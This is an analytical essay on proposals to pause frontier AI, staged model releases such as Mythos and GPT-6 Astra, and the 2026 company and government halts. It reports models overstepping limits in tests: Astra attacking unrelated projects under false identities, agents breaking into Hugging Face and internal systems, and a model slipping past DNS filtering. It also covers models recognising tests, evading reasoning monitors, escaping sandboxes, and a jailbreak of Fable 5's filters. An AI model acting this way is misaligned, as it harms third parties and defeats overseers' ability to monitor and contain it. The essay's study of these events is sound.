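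A halt would probably lower these rates, but nobody knows by how much. Governments that tried to lower the cap on a fixed schedule would be guessing, because estimates for the first year alone differ by a factor of 20.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the cap, with the power to act fast. The panel would lower the cap whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than earlier models had needed. This would work for improvements that people publish, but the panel would miss those made by a secret project, which would not report its scores.

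Lowering the cap requires monitoring ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to ban research, though they concede that doing so is normally a bad idea.

### Putting the limit into the hardware

The pause-button proposal, co-written by a member of the campaign group PauseAI, would combine three kinds of control. Technical controls change the chips themselves. A chip might cap the number of operations it performs, stop working unless its owner renews a licence, connect only to a fixed group of other chips, or run only certain models. Traceability controls include a global register of chips and identity checks on buyers of computing power. Regulatory controls limit production and exports. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that many of the hardware changes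 are not ready for use.

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a plan for a "hardwired pause", which relies much more on the chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These run finished models efficiently but restrict some of the operations that training requires. Designers could also make the chips reject any model that had not passed safety tests.

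In the third part of the plan, owners would give up their old training-capable chips as the new ones became available, according to *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint published in English. Until then, inspectors would have to watch the old chips much as they would under the MIRI plan. Fithian says the tools for doing so are still under development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

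In the most restrictive design, manufacturers build an approved model's structure and weights permanently into the chip. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because models go out of date quickly. A pause on new models would remove that drawback. *Exstill* (2026) describes a more flexible design, intended for small models, that fixes the structure but lets the owner load new weights. This is more useful to customers but would make a pause harder to enforce, because the owner could load weights from a model trained in secret.

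The restriction to approved models therefore matters as much as the missing training functions. Some post-training uses a lot of inference, because a model has to produce answers before anyone can reward the good ones. Without the restriction, a developer that was cheating could produce those answers on inference-only chips and do the rest of the training on a small stock of old chips it had kept.

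Governments could enforce the switch because so few firms can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It concludes that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. An earlier essay, *We need a hardware moratorium now*, also favoured controls on production, arguing that a data centre is much easier to hide than a chip factory.

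### Could it last ten years?

Eichengreen and colleagues write that a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Fithian says that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train Astra. By a rough calculation, if the number of chips needed fell by two-thirds each year, after ten years fewer than two could do the same job in the same time. The job would still require 1,000 chips only if efficiency improved by no more than about 1.6-fold a year, roughly half the slowest rate in the table.

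The ten-year claim is therefore plausible only if the pause also greatly slows research on algorithms. It might, because researchers could run fewer large experiments. But Eichengreen and colleagues suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared, open work. Some of what they learned there would presumably reduce the computing power needed for secret training.

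The hardwired pause deals better with another cause of erosion, the build-up of computing power. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and start again in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres during the pause, but computing power would keep growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a state that started to cheat late in such a pause would need less time to reach the frozen frontier than if it had started at the beginning. If factories make no more training-capable chips and owners retire the old ones, a cheating state has less computing power to use each year.

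### How governments could lose the option

Scher and colleagues say their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but might not be later. In an August 2026 paper, Barnett, who helped write the plan, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He lists 15 ways this could happen and judges how easily governments could reverse each. These are some of the most important.

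| What happens | Why it weakens restraint | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips spread to hidden or uncooperative owners | Inspectors can't find enough of them | With difficulty |
| Owners defeat the monitoring | Rivals stop trusting the results | Yes |
| Algorithms keep improving | Small groups of chips become dangerous | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Control has to extend to everyone who could run it | Almost impossible |
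| Society comes to depend on AI | Restrictions cost more and lose support | With difficulty |
| States refuse foreign inspection | Nobody can show that they are complying | Yes |

These are one researcher's judgements, and "yes" means only that a government could change course if it wanted to. States might never let foreigners inspect the AI chips in their military data centres, for example. If rivals stop trusting the monitoring, the last resort is to switch off the chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the power is off. That would work, but it would also stop everyone from using existing models.

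Preventing the creation of a dangerous model matters most, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore treats the capacity to restrict training separately from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training. A government that can restrict only training can do little about a model that already exists.

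Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or if people could use it to build a model that would. He assumes that current models are safe enough to keep running. Astra's skill at hacking makes this harder to assume. A treaty that also restricted Astra would need much more intrusive checks than the MIRI draft provides.

He recommends keeping the option open with measures that cost relatively little now. Someone who opposes a pause today could still support this in case they change their mind.

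### Hidden and distributed training

When Anthropic called in June 2026 for the world to have the option of a pause, it compared the task to nuclear arms control. According to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company warned that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Fithian is more confident that cheating could be detected. Astra was trained at a data centre larger than Central Park, and he argues that anyone hiding such a project would have to pretend for months that all those chips were doing something else.

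Both can be right, because Fithian is talking about training at today's frontier. A run that needs 100,000 chips is very hard to hide, unlike one that needs 100.

Chip smuggling is a reason to doubt that governments could find nearly all the chips. Fithian expects long paper trails because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities, but smugglers can falsify paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the arrest of a Californian server dealer on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore under false documents. Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At the H100 price above, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 chips. That is too few to repeat Astra's training in six months, but it is 2,000 times the number that the MIRI draft would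 allow outside monitored sites.

Investigators in these cases worked from shipping and payment records, months or years after the smuggling. American export controls regulate sales but do not check where chips end up. The cases therefore show that chips get past the present controls, but not that as many would be smuggled under a system with regular location checks.

A cheat could also link many sites that are each within the size limit. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about four years to complete 10^24 operations. Four such groups could break the cap in a year with chips worth about $2 million, and 400 groups could complete 10^26 operations in a year with chips worth about $200 million. These figures leave out the time lost to slow connections between sites. That delay is the main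 obstacle, and researchers are working to remove it.

Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters so that large models won't fit, or reduce the number of chips allowed in each. Internet providers could look for the data traffic that distributed training produces, though a skilled adversary might disguise it. Otherwise, intelligence agencies would have to detect such training. Under most of these measures, the state would monitor more people who have done nothing wrong.

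### Surveillance and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse what their agreement would create, including centralised data centres, records of who trains models and lists of researchers. They reply that governments already inspect nuclear facilities, control exports and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency could limit abuse. These safeguards would not stop a government that already watches its scientists closely from using the treaty as an excuse to watch them more.

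They also reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence it can control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. This comparison will persuade only readers who think such a system is likely to arrive soon. It also fits poorly with the authors' main fear, that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence.

The agreement would itself concentrate power. Its Executive Council would at first include only the United States and China, because a small body can change the rules quickly, and every other country would have to accept their decisions until the council expanded. The article in Mint warns that a hardwired pause could also turn frontier developers into "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position, since no newcomer could train a competing model.

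### What an agreement is for, and how it ends

Drafters have given much more thought to restrictions than to the conditions for lifting them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment. None lists conditions for ending the whole treaty. Mostly they set out how a single state can leave.

A temporary AI agreement needs more than that, and its members would first have to agree on its purpose. A government worried about extinction might lift the cap once researchers could reliably align AI with human values. A government that joined because of unemployment or military instability would have no reason to accept that condition. Scher and colleagues ask for several conditions together, including years of success in solving alignment problems, an expert consensus that the methods work, strong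 controls on misuse and an internationally monitored development project.

Such conditions are hard to judge, and people would have reasons to distort them. Finke expects companies to aim to meet whatever the text says, whether or not it makes AI safer, while others may try to keep the restrictions after the danger has passed. A council of experts could decide, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent the loss of control. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the pause preparing to rush ahead when it ended.

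Finke recommends a combination in which the cap stays in place for a fixed period and a new organisation, set up at the start, then specifies the conditions for safe development. Governments would raise the cap in steps as those conditions were met. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one. Only 28 per cent of the notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements are four months or less.

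A short notice period makes it easier for a cautious government to join, but it gives the others little time to react when a member leaves. How much this matters depends on what the departing state still owns. The nuclear deal with Iran relied on "breakout time", the time a country would need to build a weapon after deciding to break the rules, and *AI breakout time* proposes using the same measure for AI. Under the MIRI draft, breakout could be quick because the chips remain in place. If countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think breakout might take a decade or more. The hardwired pause falls somewhere in between, since a state that had retired its old chips would have to make new ones before it could train anything. *AI breakout time* attributes the failure of the Iran deal largely to politics rather than to its reliance on breakout time,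 but politics could end an AI agreement just as easily.

### Would China take part?

Fithian and Holliday study only the case in which the United States and China each want to pause if they can verify that the other has paused. Their plan shows how two willing governments could trust each other's compliance, but it does not explain why China would be willing.

China has far fewer chips than the United States. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. This gap makes it hard for China to win a race in secret, but China could still cheat. Huawei's output for a year might be enough for a training run on the scale of Astra's if it all went to one hidden site.

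A freeze would also preserve the American lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei has called the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely, and respond with the example of 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

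If China refuses, the United States could still slow down alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would then catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts the gap at six to seven months, but at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, so they would have less to copy if those laboratories slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate without losing its lead.

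*Agreements Have a Clock* finds in its model that, when the country behind keeps racing, some domestic rules reduce the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. The United States could therefore stay ahead, as ChinaTalk expects, and still leave the world in more danger.

In June 2026, Geo News reported that President Trump had discussed cooperation on AI safety during a visit to Beijing. In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither measure limits training or lets inspectors count chips. After the hardwired-pause paper appeared, Nautilus reported that the US and Chinese governments had so far refused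 to slow AI through regulation.

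## The record of staged and restricted releases

While governments have held back, companies have decided for themselves who may use a dangerous model and when, a practice that predates today's chatbots.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent text. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full one, with 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI watched for misuse, and outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it.

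In November 2019 OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. People have since used language models for spam, phishing and propaganda, but mostly models newer and better than GPT-2. The evidence fits two explanations. The delay in releasing GPT-2 may have helped, or the model may never have been good enough to be worth misusing.

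The delay was short. In August 2019 two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original three months later. Because OpenAI published the weights at each stage, it could not reverse any of the releases. In the 2026 cases the companies kept the weights on their own servers and could narrow access as well as widen it.

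### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The company's staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

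Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start.

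Access then widened in several steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The public | Fable 5, with strong filters on hacking and biology |
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer filters |
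| 21 August | Anthropic's enterprise customers | Mythos 5 scans of their own code |
| 6 October | Security professionals who pass vetting | Three tiers of access, each including Mythos 5.1 |

The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 seven days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved from judging existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

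Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and the model's output. They block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones and, to leave a margin for error, many that are probably harmless. A blocked request goes to an older model. Within days, researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite the filters, which led to the suspension of both models until 1 July. Anthropic tested the method and reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Its new classifier blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time, but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

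Anthropic took a different approach in August. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can steer the model. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches can't ask for an attack. Anthropic can therefore serve many more defenders with less strict vetting, but this doesn't help researchers who need to experiment with the model themselves.

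### Finding flaws and repairing them

Under Glasswing, far more flaws were found than fixed. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first progress report, states that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

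Mozilla employs staff to repair its own product, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that other companies build on. Some of these volunteers asked Anthropic to slow its reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, recorded the company's May count for open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures on the dashboard itself.

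| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched about three flaws a day between those dates, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that pace, clearing the existing backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived. This estimate is rough because some patches go unnoticed, so the true number of patches is probably higher, and some reports need no patch because they are mistaken or describe harmless bugs. The November count also covers flaws found with any Claude model, so it doesn't measure what Mythos Preview alone contributed.

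The number of mistaken reports is disputed. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they had reviewed, but Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that review. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 such reports did not describe vulnerabilities and rated another six as minor. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 217 entries as fixed, while its dashboard listed 629. By either count, most of the reported flaws are not known to have been fixed.

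Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, and most of the findings are still secret, so the figure can't show which explanation is right.

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing details. Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for some of the secrecy, because by industry custom people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, so that users have time to update. But the custom also meant that outsiders could check very little while Anthropic was deciding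 who would get the model.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of releasing the model to a group of partners before the public. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

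In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. It also used two zero-days while solving a benchmark, and OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. The announcement gives no total for flaws found or repaired, so Astra's benefit to defenders is harder to judge than Glasswing's.

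OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, then began releasing the model on 3 September. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got the full cybersecurity functions. OpenAI planned to extend these functions to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, but it set no date for this and didn't say how many testers there were.

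The restriction depends on filters and account checks, because everyone uses the same model. In tests with prompts written to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers should catch many of the rest. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and a monitoring system can stop Astra mid-task if its actions look unauthorised. The company warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of defenders.

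### What testers could conclude about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes Astra as better behaved than its predecessor. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and left them able to attack a second, forbidden target. Astra never attacked it, while GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 55.4 per cent of runs. *Path to Astra* gives the Sol figure as 56 per cent, and OpenAI's launch post gives it as 48 per cent.

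The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a less reassuring result from a similar approach. It simulated a hard cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach any real system, and other AI models produced all the responses it saw. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source projects unrelated to its task. It sometimes invented false identities and made honest contributions first to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs.

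Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. The 60 attacks would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it had correctly identified the environment as simulated, but AISI could not tell whether this was the case. AISI pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their task.

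Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

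OpenAI tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks that its employees had given to AI models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra still did better after the company removed cases in which either model had mentioned a test. Replayed tasks are better evidence than a staged scenario, but the company could not remove cases in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

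Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than earlier models, can do more without writing any, and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. If the trend continues, the company expects to lose much of its confidence that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It still released Astra because it judged the model more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions, though much of the evidence for this comes from tests that Astra may have recognised as tests.

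Before release, evaluators could show that Astra was dangerous when used by skilled people and that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of the situations they tried, but not that it would stay within its limits in untested situations. Staged release depends on knowing this at every step, because each new group of users brings tasks that nobody has tested.

### How long the head start lasts

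A restricted release helps defenders until attackers can use something comparable. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By some measures this took much less time. About six weeks after Glasswing began, The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch them* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, came close to Mythos Preview on most of the benchmarks for developing attacks. But Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-stage attacks, which suggests it still led on longer tasks.

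GPT-5.5 came with OpenAI's own filters. The more serious deadline for defenders is the release of an equally capable open model, because anyone can download its weights and remove its safeguards. In late 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, while AISI put the gap at four to eight months. Counting from 7 April, those estimates would give defenders until some time between early July and early December 2026.

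These are estimates for general ability, and the gap in hacking skill could be longer. But by early November, when most of that period had passed, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. That figure also leaves out a large review backlog, since outside firms had examined only 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged.

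Others may already be finding the same flaws. In VulnCheck's figures, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 two months later. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the actual increase may have been more gradual. A duplicate can also be good news if the other finder was a defender who fixed the flaw.

More time would help only if people used it to fix flaws. Companies can fix their own code quickly. Enterprise customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker, generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects lack people to check reports and write reliable patches, so a longer restriction on Mythos would have done little for these projects unless the people doing that work also got help.

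### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test went beyond their task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. Rules about who may use a model after release could not have prevented the attack, because it happened during an internal test.

OpenAI said that Astra was not involved. It also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company was protecting outsiders better from its customers' use of its models than from its own use of them.

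Besides halting some training, OpenAI responded by restricting internal use. It isolated its most capable models more strictly, encrypted saved copies and began monitoring all Astra work that involved tools, with staff on call to stop it. New versions now have to pass alignment tests before employees can use them, and only some employees may use them at first, which is a form of staged release inside the company. This staging might have prevented the July incident, but OpenAI adopted it only afterwards and can relax it at any time.

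The danger extended beyond one company and one summer. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the newest Mythos model was less likely to break out of isolated test environments. Some risk remains, including to people who have never used the model.

### Who gets protected first

The case for private restriction is strongest in the first weeks, when one company has a dangerous tool and hardly anyone is ready for it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the April decision because the software industry needed time to prepare. Prioritising widely used software also protects people outside the programme. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than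 100 million people. An immediate public release would have given attackers access at the same time as defenders.

Anthropic drew up the list. All 11 launch partners were American, and four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, were also investors in the company. The partners were sensible choices because much of the world runs on their software, but a foreign hospital or a small rival left off the list had no way to appeal. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. OpenAI was vetting security researchers under a similar two-tier system.

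The June expansion answered some of the criticism. It added water, power and healthcare organisations, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not name the new organisations. Withholding the names may keep attackers from learning whom to target, but it also stops the public from checking whether organisations were chosen for their need or their influence.

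About 200 organisations then had access, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. CyberScoop cited a joint report in which the security bodies Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP predicted that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term. Those outside the programme had to rely on weaker models and patches that others made.

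Anthropic's spending also suited large partners better than volunteers. The $100 million in credits paid for use of its own model, which was good at finding flaws, but the shortage was of human labour. The $35 million fund the company announced in August for patching open-source software also consists of credits.

A company that controls access can also act faster than a regulator and correct its mistakes. Anthropic widened access to Mythos within two months and later found a way to share the model's results without sharing the model. It had commercial reasons both to restrict access, which made the model famous, and to widen it, which made the model profitable. In April the company suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like Glasswing, but in October it was still vetting the applicants itself.

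## The record of halts by companies and governments

Besides restricting access, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work in 2026 after their models went beyond their limits in tests. The US government also made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using. Anthropic later delayed its next model, though no incident had prompted the delay. Neither company stopped developing AI altogether.

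| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, under government order, June | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Use of less capable models | A way round Fable 5's filters | 19 days | In practice, a stronger filter | Every customer |
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | New security and monitoring standards | OpenAI |
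| Anthropic, summer | Riskier reinforcement learning; outside cybersecurity tests | Other training | Claude's unauthorised actions in tests | Several weeks | The company's own security criteria | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Public products | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | 11 days | Repairs after simulated escapes | OpenAI |
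| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of the next model; general release of some models | Smaller research projects | None; a precaution | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress | Anthropic, perhaps with embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's waiting rule | Use of a new frontier model to build better ones | Safety and security work with that model | The end of the model's training | 14 days each time | The end of the 14 days | Anthropic, perhaps with embedded evaluators |

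### The government order in June

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 became public, because of the weakness that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5's filters. The Next Web dates the shutdown to 12 June. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* states that the US Commerce Department forced the suspension, and that the company could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. Security teams that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software also lost access to it.

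That account does not name the legal power behind the order or explain why a narrower order was impossible. The department's main power over technology is export control, which depends on who receives a product. If it used that power here, Anthropic would have had to exclude every forbidden recipient, and a company that cannot check the nationality of all its users may have to shut out all of them. This explanation is a guess, but the legal basis matters to anyone who hopes to repeat the action, because an export rule may not reach a model that a company uses only at home.

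Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, with its new classifier in place. The company maintained that rival systems could already reproduce the flaw. If so, the order took one company's models off the market for 19 days while others kept selling models with the same capability.

A government can evidently make a company withdraw a model within days, and customers will notice at once if the company disobeys. Outsiders have no similar way to tell whether a training run has stopped.

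### OpenAI's summer halt

On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). The same agents had attacked Hugging Face about a week earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that they had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

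OpenAI then imposed several overlapping halts, which it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It first prevented frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. The company also stopped reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs, for two weeks on the newest models intended for release.

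The largest planned run waited longer. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, but on 1 September was still holding back some smaller experiments.

Safety research had first priority for the new secure environments, which partly answers the worry that a halt will stop researchers from running the models they need to study. A company that halts its own work can choose what to exempt, but a law would have to define safety research in advance, and developers would have an incentive to stretch the definition.

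Before work could resume, OpenAI required stronger isolation, so that a single break-in would not give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. It also built a new monitoring system, in which detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

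OpenAI wrote these conditions during the halt and decided for itself when it had met them. It told the public about the two-week pause only after the pause had ended.

### The September halt and how it ended

The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September an internal model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to ask an outside chatbot who the person was. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the chatbot couldn't identify the person and asked for more information.

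The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI's investigation found that an expected automatic shutdown had not happened, which confused the staff. In August the company had promised that staff would pause such activity unless they could rule out a real problem within half an hour.

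OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and gave them code and hints to help. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with each other across barriers. OpenAI said none of the routes to the internet was trivial to exploit while evading its monitors.

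The company repaired the flaws and resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped. Outsiders learned this only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody knew the error was a security problem, and no new version had come out. The halt therefore also helped some people outside OpenAI.

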